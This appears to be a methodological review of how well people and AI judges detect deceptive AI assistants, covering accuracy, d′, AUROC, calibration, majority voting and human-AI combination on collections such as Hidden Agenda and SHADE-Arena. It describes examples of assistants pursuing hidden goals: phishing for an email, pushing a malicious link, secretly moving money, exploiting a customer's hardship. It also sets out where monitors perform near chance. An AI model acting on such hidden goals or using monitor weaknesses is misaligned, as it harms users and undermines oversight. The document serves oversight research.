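RogueAI's players could follow up an evasive answer, but a transcript reader has to rely on someone else's questions. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from the Turing test, in which a person questions a hidden partner and decides whether it is a human or an AI. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 psychology students each read 50 of 500 recorded tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. But the questioners came from social media, so the difference could be due to who the participants were rather than whether they read or asked the questions.

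In 2025, Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment in *Judging the Judges* with readers and questioners from the same student population, tested over the same period. This time the readers were right 60% of the time and the questioners 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the earlier gap therefore probably came from how participants were chosen. The readers did about as well as the questioners when the partner was human (73% and 71%) but somewhat worse when it was an AI (53% and 60%), so readers may still be at a small disadvantage.

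These results apply only indirectly to deceptive assistants. The students were judging whether someone was human, often by tone, slang and perfect grammar, which don't help detect a hidden aim. The readers also benefited from probing questions, because the original questioners were trying to expose their partners. A user who wants gardening advice has no reason to test the tutor, so a reader who wonders why the tutor wants a researcher's email address may find that the user never asked.

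In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, readers judged interviewees more accurately when the interviewer had asked questions the interviewee wasn't expecting. Readers will therefore probably do worse with ordinary conversations than with interrogations.

Someone reading a transcript can compare the assistant's later claims with its earlier ones, and isn't the person it is trying to persuade. That could be an advantage, given how often GPT-4.5 talked people out of correct answers.

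To test whether asking questions helped the RogueAI players, researchers could show both suspects' transcripts to new people and have them choose between the two, as the players did. If these readers were also right about 57% of the time, asking questions would have given the players no overall advantage. Another group could read one suspect's transcript at a time and answer yes or no, which would show how much the players gained from having two suspects to compare.

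## Scoring the answers

RogueAI's 56.6% accuracy can't be compared directly with the 77.8% that individual raters scored on Hidden Agenda or the 43.8% they scored on SHADE-Arena. Besides people's ability to tell deceptive assistants from honest ones, accuracy depends on what share of the transcripts are deceptive, how readily people accuse, and whether they see one assistant at a time or two.

### The mix of transcripts

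If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of transcripts that are deceptive, then

accuracy = *b* × hit rate + (1 − *b*) × correct-rejection rate

The correct-rejection rate is the share of controls that raters clear, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. This is the formula that Levine and Park use for lies and truths, applied to transcripts. Someone who answers "suspicious" every time has a hit rate of 1 and a correct-rejection rate of 0, and so scores *b*, the share of transcripts that are deceptive. This score is 64% on Hidden Agenda and 67% on both Web of Lies and SHADE-Arena in Xu and colleagues' collections. Their raters beat it by 14 points on Hidden Agenda and by 6 on Web of Lies, but fell 23 points short of it on SHADE-Arena.

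*Deceptively simple* points out that when a test has unequal numbers of honest and deceptive statements, a bias towards the more common answer raises the score and can look like skill. People don't seem to correct for the mix themselves. In three experiments with 568 participants in total, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest statements (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose linearly with that share, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

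Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix by giving both kinds of transcript equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + correct-rejection rate) ÷ 2

Under this measure, answering "suspicious" every time scores 50%, whatever the share of deceptive transcripts. Xu and colleagues don't publish the two rates, but the overall accuracy they report limits what those rates could be. If the SHADE-Arena raters cleared every control, the controls, which make up 33% of the transcripts, would supply 33 of the 43.8 percentage points of accuracy. The other 10.8 points would come from the deceptive 67%, for a hit rate of 16%. If the raters instead accused every agent in the controls, all 43.8 points would come from the deceptive transcripts, for a hit rate of 65%. The same reasoning gives limits for the other collections.

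| Collection | Always "suspicious" | Individual answers correct | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 77.8% | 65% to 100% | 0% to 62% | 69% to 83% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 60% to 100% | 0% to 81% | 60% to 80% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 43.8% | 16% to 65% | 0% to 100% | 33% to 58% |

The lowest hit rate in each row goes with the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest balanced accuracy. SHADE-Arena's raters may therefore have missed five in six saboteurs and falsely accused nobody, or caught two-thirds of the saboteurs and falsely accused everyone else. Their balanced accuracy was at most 58%. Balanced accuracy on Web of Lies was at least 60%, so a tendency to answer "suspicious" can't fully explain those raters' results.

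All of this assumes that the 60% of transcripts used for testing had the same share of deceptive transcripts as the full collection. Xu and colleagues split each collection separately, but don't say whether they kept that share equal. A random split of SHADE-Arena would usually put between 38 and 48 deceptive transcripts in the test part, compared with 43 for an exact match. At 38 or 48, the limits on balanced accuracy would move by about four or five points. The limits also don't account for wrong labels or for sampling error, which is larger than this shift.

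### Separating skill from readiness to accuse

Balanced accuracy doesn't fully separate skill from bias, because a rater who strongly favours either answer loses more on one kind of transcript than they gain on the other. Signal detection theory has a measure designed to separate the two.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains signal detection theory, which can be applied to transcripts. The rater forms an impression of how suspicious the assistant in each transcript seems. Deceptive assistants seem more suspicious on average, but some honest ones seem suspicious and some deceptive ones seem harmless, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The rater answers "suspicious" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. With a lower threshold, the rater catches more deceptive assistants but also accuses more honest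 ones. The rater can catch more deceptive assistants while accusing fewer honest ones only if the curves are farther apart.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is that distance, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The threshold has its own measure:

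c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is 0, the rater favours neither answer. A positive c means the rater leans towards "not suspicious", and a negative c towards "suspicious". For human lies, Bond and DePaulo found average rates of 47% hits and 39% false alarms, which give a c of about 0.18, a mild leaning towards belief.

Three invented raters show how much the threshold matters. Their sensitivity is almost the same.

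| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy if two-thirds are deceptive | Accuracy if one-third are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 65% | 57% | 73% |
| Accusing | 88% | 56% | 1.02 | −0.66 | 66% | 73% | 59% |

On a set like Xu and colleagues', the accusing rater would seem far better than the cautious one. If most of the transcripts were honest, the cautious rater would seem better, although neither would have improved at judging transcripts.

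The same problem appeared in medicine in the 1940s, when it became clear that radiologists often classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the reason was unknown until researchers found that it was partly a difference in the radiologists' thresholds. Better training in reading X-rays would not have fixed that difference. The remedy was to have the radiologists go through all the images with a low threshold, then use a high threshold to re-examine the ones they had flagged.

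d′ often ranks people much as plain accuracy does. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgements, found the two almost perfectly correlated. The signal-detection measures of bias did not agree with the raw ones, and the paper recommends reporting both kinds. Accuracy and d′ can disagree more when the mix of honest and deceptive transcripts is uneven, as the cautious and accusing raters show.

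d′ also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true for AI transcripts. If the widths differ, d′ changes when the rater's threshold moves, even though the rater's skill stays the same. Deceptive transcripts probably vary more than controls, since they range from a tutor that begs for an email address to an agent that changes one number in a spreadsheet. Researchers can check whether the widths differ if raters score how suspicious each transcript seems, but not if they only answer yes or no.

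d′ has no finite value when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0% or 100%. Xu and colleagues' raters typically saw two deceptive transcripts and one control. The false-alarm rate on a single control is always 0% or 100%, so nobody could calculate d′ for such a rater. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of transcripts of each kind. With this correction, a rater who judged two deceptive transcripts and one control perfectly would get a d′ of 1.6, while one who judged 20 deceptive transcripts and 10 controls perfectly would get 3.7. The difference comes entirely from the number of transcripts, so corrected values from short sessions are weak evidence of an individual rater's ability.

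### Converting a forced choice

In signal detection terms, a player in a forced choice has two impressions and accuses whichever suspect seems more suspicious. The difference between two impressions is √2 times as variable as either one alone, which leads to the conversion

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

For RogueAI, z(56.6%) is 0.166, so d′ is about 0.24, the same as the average Bond and DePaulo found for people judging other people's lies. An unbiased rater with this sensitivity would answer about 55% of yes-or-no questions correctly. So nearly two points of the players' score came from the format.

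The 95% interval for the players' accuracy, 52% to 61%, corresponds to a d′ between about 0.06 and 0.41. Their true d′ might therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the usual figure for human lies. The conversion also assumes players had no general preference for accusing the first or second suspect. Candussio and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so such a preference would add noise without making players more likely to accuse the liar.

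If Hidden Agenda's raters were equally accurate on deceptive transcripts and controls, their 77.8% would mean a d′ of about 1.5. That would put the two results much further apart than 56.6% and 77.8% suggest. But the difference doesn't show whether detecting deception is easier by reading than by questioning, because the deceptions were so different and the Hidden Agenda controls may have been recognizable as controls.

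### AUROC, step by step

A yes-or-no answer shows a rater's performance at one threshold. Suspicion scores show it at every threshold, and AUROC sums up the result. Suppose a rater gives these scores:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Controls | 60 | 40 | 10 |

There are nine ways to pair a deceptive transcript with a control. The 85 beats all three controls, for 3 points. The 60 ties with one control, which counts as half, and beats the other two, for 2.5 points. The 30 beats only the 10, for 1 point. AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs:

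(3 + 2.5 + 1) ÷ 9 = 0.72

So a random deceptive transcript has a 72% chance of getting a higher score than a random control, if ties count as half.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which describes another way to calculate the same number. If the rater flags only transcripts that score above 80, the hit rate is 1 in 3 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Flagging everything above 50 gives a hit rate of 2 in 3 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3, and flagging everything above 20 raises them to 3 in 3 and 2 in 3. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

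A scale with *r* steps gives *r* − 1 points on that curve, not counting its two ends. Xu and colleagues' slider could give many points. A yes-or-no answer combined with a five-point confidence scale gives ten levels of suspicion, and so nine points. The shape of the curve also shows whether the two sets of impressions are equally spread out, as d′ assumes.

AUROC is based on pairs of one deceptive transcript and one control, so it can be compared directly with the share of right choices in a forced-choice test. People whose suspicion scores had an AUROC of about 0.57 would be expected to match RogueAI's 56.6%. This is the easiest way to compare the game with a study that collects ratings.

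AUROC has two weaknesses for a human baseline. It doesn't measure where people would set the threshold for calling an assistant deceptive, so a rater with an excellent AUROC could still judge every assistant honest. Pooling scores from many raters can also lower it, because a rater who gives a 40 may be as suspicious as another who gives a 70. If each rater judged 20 or more transcripts, researchers could calculate AUROC for each person and average the results, but with three transcripts each, they have to pool the scores.

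### When confidence is informative

Researchers can also use confidence ratings to test whether reviewers who feel sure are more likely to be right. Part of this is calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, calibrated reviewers correctly judge 80% of the transcripts on which they claim to be 80% sure. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. This average is called the expected calibration error, and 0 is perfect.

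The Brier score checks each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (stated chance of being right − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time gives an average score of 0.25.

Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two raters each judge 100 transcripts and get 77 right. The first says "77% sure" every time. The second says "95% sure" 60 times and is right on 57 of them, and says "50% sure" 40 times and is right on 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second rater's confidence helps a supervisor choose which answers to recheck, because the 40 "50% sure" answers contain 20 of the 23 mistakes. The second rater also has a better Brier score (0.13 against 0.18) and does better on an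 AUROC that compares confidence on right answers with confidence on wrong ones (0.80 against 0.50). This AUROC measures whether people know when they are right, unlike the one built from suspicion scores, which measures whether they can spot deception.

GPT-5-mini, the AI model in Xu and colleagues' study, performed almost exactly like the rater who always says 77%. It was right on 76.8% of the 306 transcripts. The researchers tried 39 ways of deriving confidence from its answers, about half of them with a recalibration step. The best recalibrated versions had a calibration error of about 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.18, the same Brier score that stating 76.8% every time would have produced. No method had an AUROC above 0.53 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

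GPT-5-mini's confidence didn't reflect which collection a transcript came from. The model was right on 59.4% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, which implies 86% on the other two collections. Using those two percentages as its confidence would have produced an AUROC of about 0.67. Recalibration can't fix this, because it only relabels the confidence levels and can't separate two answers that had the same level.

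Xu and colleagues report people's confidence only for all their test questions combined, including the science and logic problems. Majority votes were right on 49.9% of these questions, and the raw confidence behind them had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. This may be partly because zero on the confidence slider meant "completely unsure" rather than "certainly wrong". Recalibration improved the score to 0.222, so people's confidence did contain some information. But they may only have felt less sure about graduate-level chemistry than about a chat with a tutor. The researchers have the data to check whether raters who were sure about a transcript were right more often than those who hesitated, but they don't report this.

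### How precise a score is

The majority of raters was right about 50 of the 60 Hidden Agenda test transcripts, or 83.3%. The textbook interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of transcripts. It gives 74% to 93%. This formula is unreliable for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. A better method, the Wilson interval, asks which true accuracies would make a result like 50 out of 60 unsurprising, and gives 72% to 91%.

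False-alarm rates are even less certain because only about 22 of those 60 transcripts were controls. If raters had accused the assistant in 6 of them, the false-alarm rate would be 27%, with an interval from 13% to 48%. A builder who expects readers to care about false accusations should include as many controls as deceptive transcripts.

Collecting more answers to the same transcripts helps less than it seems to. Three people judged each Hidden Agenda transcript, which makes 180 answers. If one transcript contains a glaring request for an email address, all three will probably catch it, and the second and third answers add little. The usual adjustment is

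effective number of answers = total ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

where *m* is the number of answers per transcript and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same transcript. With a correlation of 0.4, the 180 answers are worth 100. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 60. To estimate average accuracy, a researcher who can afford 180 answers should therefore spread them over 180 transcripts if possible, though some overlap is necessary to measure agreement.

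Research on human lies gives a strong reason to put transcripts first. In an experiment used by Levine et al. (2021), 50 people answered questions, half of them deceptively, and judged one another, producing 19,348 usable judgements. Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across judges but 8 across the people they judged. With nearly 400 judgements per person, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.5 points. So the judges hardly differed in ability, while some speakers were much harder to judge correctly than others.

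Levine et al. then simulated thousands of smaller experiments by sampling from these data. The results varied less as the total number of judgements grew, and experiments with few speakers risked unusual results that might not replicate. Yet the median experiment in Bond and DePaulo's collection used 16 speakers.

The speaker may matter less than the individual message. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* analysed more than 45,000 judgements of several messages from each speaker. Differences in how easy the messages were to judge explained 21% of the variance, but speakers did not differ in this way. This suggests that many conversations with one AI model may be more useful than one conversation with each of a few models. The task behind a transcript can matter too. SHADE-Arena's 106 transcripts come from only 26 tasks, and a rater who misses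 one leak of confidential files may also miss another.

### Models that account for raters and transcripts

A statistical model can handle all of this at once. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend one that predicts every single answer. In simplified form:

z(chance of answering "suspicious") = −c + d′ × *x* + rater effect + transcript effect

Here *x* is ½ for a deceptive transcript and −½ for a control. The rater effect accounts for some people being more likely to accuse than others, and the fuller version also accounts for differences in their sensitivity. The transcript effect accounts for one assistant seeming less trustworthy than another, whether or not it is deceiving anyone. Statisticians call these random effects because the model treats the raters and transcripts as samples from larger populations.

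The model bases its estimate for each rater partly on that person's own answers and partly on everyone else's. The estimate for a rater who judged three transcripts stays close to the average, while the estimate for one who judged 100 can move further from it. d′ stays finite even for a rater with no false alarms, so there is no need to add half a false alarm to the count.

Zloteanu and Vuorre demonstrate the method on artificial data modelled on a real experiment, with 106 judges and 40 statements. The estimate of d′ was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating the 4,240 answers as independent would have given an interval of only about ±0.08. That narrower interval would seem to rule out any useful ability, but with 40 statements, the true d′ could still be well above the average for human lie detection.

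Ignoring this can produce false discoveries. In the first study of *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the conventional analysis, which averages over the people judged, supported the researchers' hypotheses, but a model with random effects did not. Later studies with better statistical power did support the hypotheses, so the first study may have had too few stimuli to test them adequately.

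Readers also need the raw percentages alongside the results of any statistical model. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues' model estimated almost no difference between the AI and unaided individuals, with an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference. But the AI was right on 37.7% of these items and the individuals on 28.4%, a nine-point gap that readers could not see from the odds ratio alone.

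### How many judgements are enough

The number of judgements a study needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true accuracy of *p* differs from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

independent judgements. For an accuracy of 56.6%, that is about 450, slightly more than RogueAI's 415 completed games. An accuracy of 60% would need only about 195, while 54%, the average for human lies, would need more than 1,200.

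Repeated judgements of the same transcript, or by the same person, don't each count as a full independent judgement. RogueAI let people play more than once, and Candussio and colleagues recorded no personal information, so they would have trouble working out which games shared a player. They recommend a model with random effects for a study meant to confirm their findings about how the liar writes, and such a model would also suit an analysis of the players' accuracy.

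Any such calculation depends on how accurately the size of the effect was guessed. Before collecting data, Xu and colleagues simulated studies of different sizes and concluded that 1,500 items would reliably show whether combined human and AI answers beat AI alone. They based this on an earlier study in which the combination scored 89.3% and the AI 87.7%. In their data the advantage was only 0.4 points, and they put their chance of detecting an effect that small at 5.4%. They also planned for the whole set of questions, so they did not choose the number of transcripts to measure the hit rate precisely.

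### Why a majority vote may not help

If the mistakes of Xu and colleagues' three raters had been unrelated, their majority vote would have been 87% accurate on Hidden Agenda, but it was 83.3% accurate. The gap comes from split votes, where the majority either corrects a lone mistaken rater or overrules a lone correct one. With unrelated mistakes, about 24 of the 60 transcripts would have had exactly two correct answers and 7 exactly one, a difference of 17. The published scores imply a difference of 10. On Web of Lies, they imply no difference, so the majority overruled a lone correct rater as often as it corrected a lone mistaken one. Chance could explain the Hidden Agenda result, but probably not the Web of Lies result.

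When nearly everyone misjudges the same transcripts, adding raters can make a group more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose each rater has a 95% chance of being right about 45 easy transcripts and a 26% chance on 15 hard ones. Their average accuracy is 77.8%, the same as the real raters'. A majority vote among three raises accuracy to 99% on the easy transcripts but lowers it to 17% on the hard ones, for 79% overall. With 101 raters, the majority would be right about practically all the easy transcripts and none of the hard ones, and overall accuracy would fall to 75%.

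Majority voting also magnifies a leaning that raters share. If three cautious raters each had 40% hits and 10% false alarms, and their answers were otherwise unrelated, their majority would catch only 35% of the deceptive assistants and accuse 3% of the honest ones. If one "suspicious" answer were enough to flag a transcript, they would catch 78% and accuse 27%. The voting rule sets a threshold for the group just as each rater sets a personal one, so a majority score applies only to reviewers who also decide by majority.

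### What to report

Researchers who publish a human baseline for detecting deception should give:

- the number of deceptive and control transcripts that they actually scored, after setting any aside for tuning
- the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each collection, with the score for always answering "suspicious"
- balanced accuracy, d′ and c, with intervals and any correction for rates of 0% or 100%
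- AUROC if raters gave suspicion scores, and how the researchers combined scores from different people
- the Brier score and calibration for transcripts alone, next to the Brier score for stating the average accuracy every time
- the number of raters per transcript and transcripts per rater, and how much accuracy varied across each
- individual accuracy as well as any majority score, with the voting rule and the treatment of ties
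- the full table of answers, with one row for each rater's judgement of each transcript and a code for the task it came from

With the full table, other researchers can calculate everything else on the list themselves, including measures that the original team didn't consider.

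## Comparing and combining people with AI judges

Human and AI scores are comparable only if both judges see the same transcripts, answer the same question, and have similar tools. Neither should have information that the other lacks, such as the assistant's private reasoning, and each verdict should be based on the same number of votes.

Xu and colleagues met some of these conditions. Their raters and GPT-5-mini, a small model that is now well behind newer ones, judged the same transcripts. But they took the majority of three answers as the human verdict and the majority of 20 as the model's. Raters could also search the web and consult AI tools, while the model seems to have relied on what it had learned in training.

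The model's 20 votes probably helped it less than 20 independent votes would have, since repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes. On Hidden Agenda, people beat the model only when their votes were combined. The raters' majority was right on 83.3% of transcripts and the model on 81.7%, a difference of one transcript in 60, while a single rater was right 77.8% of the time.

The published accuracies also show how often each side was right when the other was wrong.

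| Collection | Both right | Only people right | Only GPT-5-mini right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (60) | 43 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Web of Lies (60) | 37 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| SHADE-Arena (64) | 13 | 14 | 24 | 13 |

GPT-5-mini was right on 81.7% of the Web of Lies transcripts and 57.8% of the SHADE-Arena ones, ahead of the raters on both. However, only the transcripts on which the model and the raters disagreed can show which was better. The model was right on 12 of these and the raters on 7 in Web of Lies (p = 0.36), and the split was 24 to 14 in SHADE-Arena (p = 0.14), so chance could explain either lead. Over all three collections, the model was right on 73% and the raters on 66%, which could also be chance (p = 0.12). So although the model clearly beat the raters on the benchmark as a whole (68.9% against 49.9%), the study doesn't establish that it was better at detecting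 deception. Like the raters, it would have done better on SHADE-Arena by calling every agent suspicious, which scores 67%.

### Do people catch what the model misses?

People could still be worth including if they were right where the model was wrong. To measure this, Xu and colleagues calculated how accurate a hypothetical judge would be if it chose the right answer whenever either the people or the model had it. This judge would score 93.3% on Hidden Agenda and on Web of Lies, and 79.7% on SHADE-Arena, which is 11.7, 11.7 and 21.9 percentage points better than the model alone. The researchers conclude that deception detection is a particularly promising area for combining people with AI.

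These gains are less impressive than they look because the question has only two answers. When two judges disagree, one must be right, so a perfect referee would gain accuracy even if coin flips replaced the raters' answers. The coin flips would be right on half of the model's mistakes on average, for a gain of 9.2 points on Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies and 21.1 on SHADE-Arena. The raters were right on 28 of the 49 transcripts the model misjudged, or 57% (95% interval: 43% to 70%), so they may have been no better than coin flips on those transcripts.

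Raters and the model can also appear to have different skills when they differ only in how readily they suspect sabotage. If raters judged most SHADE-Arena agents innocent while the model flagged most of them as saboteurs, the two would often disagree, with the raters mostly right about the controls and the model mostly right about the saboteurs. Reporting hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for raters and the model would show whether this happened.

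There is some evidence that people and the model notice different things, since people caught requests for a researcher's email address and the model caught suspicious links. But Xu and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the errors on Hidden Agenda "almost perfectly non overlapping". The model also misjudged four of the ten transcripts that the raters got wrong, when we would expect about two if the errors were independent.

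### Why confidence couldn't decide who should judge

In practice, no one can always tell whether the people or the model are right, so Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide whose answer to accept. In the simplest version, they kept the model's answer if its confidence was above a threshold and took the human majority's answer otherwise. Other versions also used the people's confidence. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

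The best versions raised accuracy on the whole benchmark from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of four questions in 952. None of the four was a transcript, and on each deception collection these versions scored the same as the model alone.

The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Over the whole benchmark, the best confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.81 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but on the deception collections AUROCs were near 0.50, which is about chance level. Suppose a company asks people to judge the 20% of SHADE-Arena transcripts on which the model is least confident. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the model would be right on about 58% of these, the same as on the rest. People would be right on about 42%, so overall accuracy would fall by about three points.

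For example, Xu and colleagues picked out the questions in each collection on which the model was least confident. In the test part, 17 of these were deception transcripts, and the model was right on 14 of them (82%), compared with 73% of all the deception transcripts.

The transcript itself might provide a better signal, such as whether it contains a link. But Shi and colleagues gained almost nothing when they tried assigning transcripts by written rules of this kind, and a rule can only help if people really are better than the AI judge at the transcripts they get.

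### Showing people the model's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. In one condition, 46 new raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each, before answering. Across the 122 test questions of all kinds, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%.

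Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues infer that people mostly accepted good suggestions rather than correcting bad ones. That is plausible, but the difference between the two gains could also be chance (p ≈ 0.09).

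There is much less evidence on deception, because it comes from those 17 transcripts: seven from Hidden Agenda, six from SHADE-Arena and four from Web of Lies. The majority of unaided raters was right on nine of them, the majority of assisted raters on 13, and the model alone on 14, so the assisted raters would have done slightly better by copying the model. The model was wrong on only three, far too few to show whether people could overrule it when it was wrong.

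It is also unclear what this kind of help means for a yes-or-no question, since the two most likely answers are "yes" and "no". Any benefit must then have come from the explanations or from which answer the model listed first. But Xu and colleagues count five deception transcripts on which neither suggestion was right, which is impossible if one was "yes" and the other "no". The model may sometimes have given the same verdict twice with different reasons.

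### Splitting the task into smaller questions

Another group of 59 raters worked on parts of the task. GPT-5-mini divided each item into subtasks, answered them and gave a confidence level for each answer. The raters had to answer any subtask where that level was below 0.8. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

This worked well for some ordinary questions. For example, to find a politician who started a job in the same year as two other events, people can look up each fact separately. But on the deception transcripts, the final answer was wrong all 17 times. The paper's main text reports this as "+0pp", which reads as no change from the unaided raters, but its appendix tables show that the number of correct answers fell from nine out of 17 to zero.

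The subtasks focused on the subject matter of the transcripts, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, a tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on matters such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns, answered all of them confidently and left none for people.

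Losing the question doesn't fully explain a score of zero, because a system that answered "yes" or "no" at random would be right about half the time. One that always answered "no" would be right about the controls, and a random set of 17 transcripts would almost certainly include some. Perhaps the last step often returned something other than a verdict, such as gardening advice, which counted as wrong. This way of dividing the task failed, but we can learn very little from the result about how well people detect deception when they work on parts of a transcript.

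Xu and colleagues propose subtasks for checking whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted by an AI.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on users rather than reviewers. Their interface labelled manipulative tactics in each of an assistant's messages, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden aim it might serve. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who didn't.

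In an earlier trial of such help with 12 people, participants paid attention to short tags under the messages but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic detected so far. The main experiment had no honest assistants, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A display that put warnings on every conversation might have protected people equally well while also turning them against good advice.

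### How newer AI judges perform

GPT-5-mini's scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models are generally better at telling human speakers from AI ones on *Inverse Turing Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 is right on about 78% of pairs, but that task involves no deception. No published study seems to have compared models from late 2026 with people on the same labelled transcripts of deceptive assistants. The existing tests report AI scores without human scores for comparison.

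*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can recognise replies in which a customer-service assistant with a hidden sales goal exploits a customer's situation. In one example, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant, which the airline has secretly told to promote the voucher, presents the customer's shortage of money as a reason to accept it. Without special training, judges including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged at most 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

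AI judges did much better in a July 2026 lie-detection competition with 19 teams, described by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that competed. Teams built detectors for lies told by models from three families, some of which had extra training to lie in particular styles. The organisers labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said without pressure. Some detectors could use the suspect model's internal signals. The others could only read the conversation and question the suspect, using a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as judge.

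A simple judge that read the conversation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one of the two test collections, so there was little left to improve. On the other collection it averaged about 0.56, close to guessing. EleutherAI raised that to 0.88 by giving the judge a procedure:

1. The judge answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a plain list of factual claims, leaving out the tone and the padding.
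3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. It decides again with the two options in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever comes first.

Across both collections, this method reached 0.93, and a version that also used internal signals reached 0.95. On the last day, another team overtook both, with about 0.95 and 0.97. The procedure would be easy to try with people. Raters who wrote down their own answer before reading the assistant's might be less likely to believe a fluent but false one.

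The competition had no human baseline to compare these scores with. Some of the lies in the practice data would have fooled nobody, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. Others, such as a wrong capital for Wyoming, would fool some people but not someone who looked it up.

EleutherAI also found that AI judges have a source of information that people lack. In a separate experiment, they picked 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Although the replies were identical, three AI judges distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The judges seem to have inferred what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. When either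 Gemma or the judge didn't know an answer, the other usually didn't know it either.

People can't estimate what a language model knows as easily as an AI judge can, so the same transcript gives them slightly different information. The AI judges' advantage may also be limited to factual claims. EleutherAI warn that omissions and distorted reports of an agent's work are harder to label and detect. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), where the lies appear to have come from people, AI models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. They accepted 58.3% of the statements as true, so they tended to believe statements much as people do.

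### Judges chosen for agreeing with people

Many studies use people and AI judges together. People label a small sample, researchers check whether an AI judge agrees with them, and the judge then labels the rest. Researchers treat the human labels as correct, so the agreement check measures how well the judge imitates people.

Asad and colleagues compared their AI monitor, GPT-5-Nano, with the majority labels of student annotators on 231 responses. The annotators flagged 94% of the responses that the monitor flagged as deceptive, and the monitor flagged 89% of those that the annotators flagged. These figures combine into an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive responses. The score is high partly because the annotators seem to have flagged about 68% of the responses, so a monitor that flagged every response would have scored 0.81. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.75.

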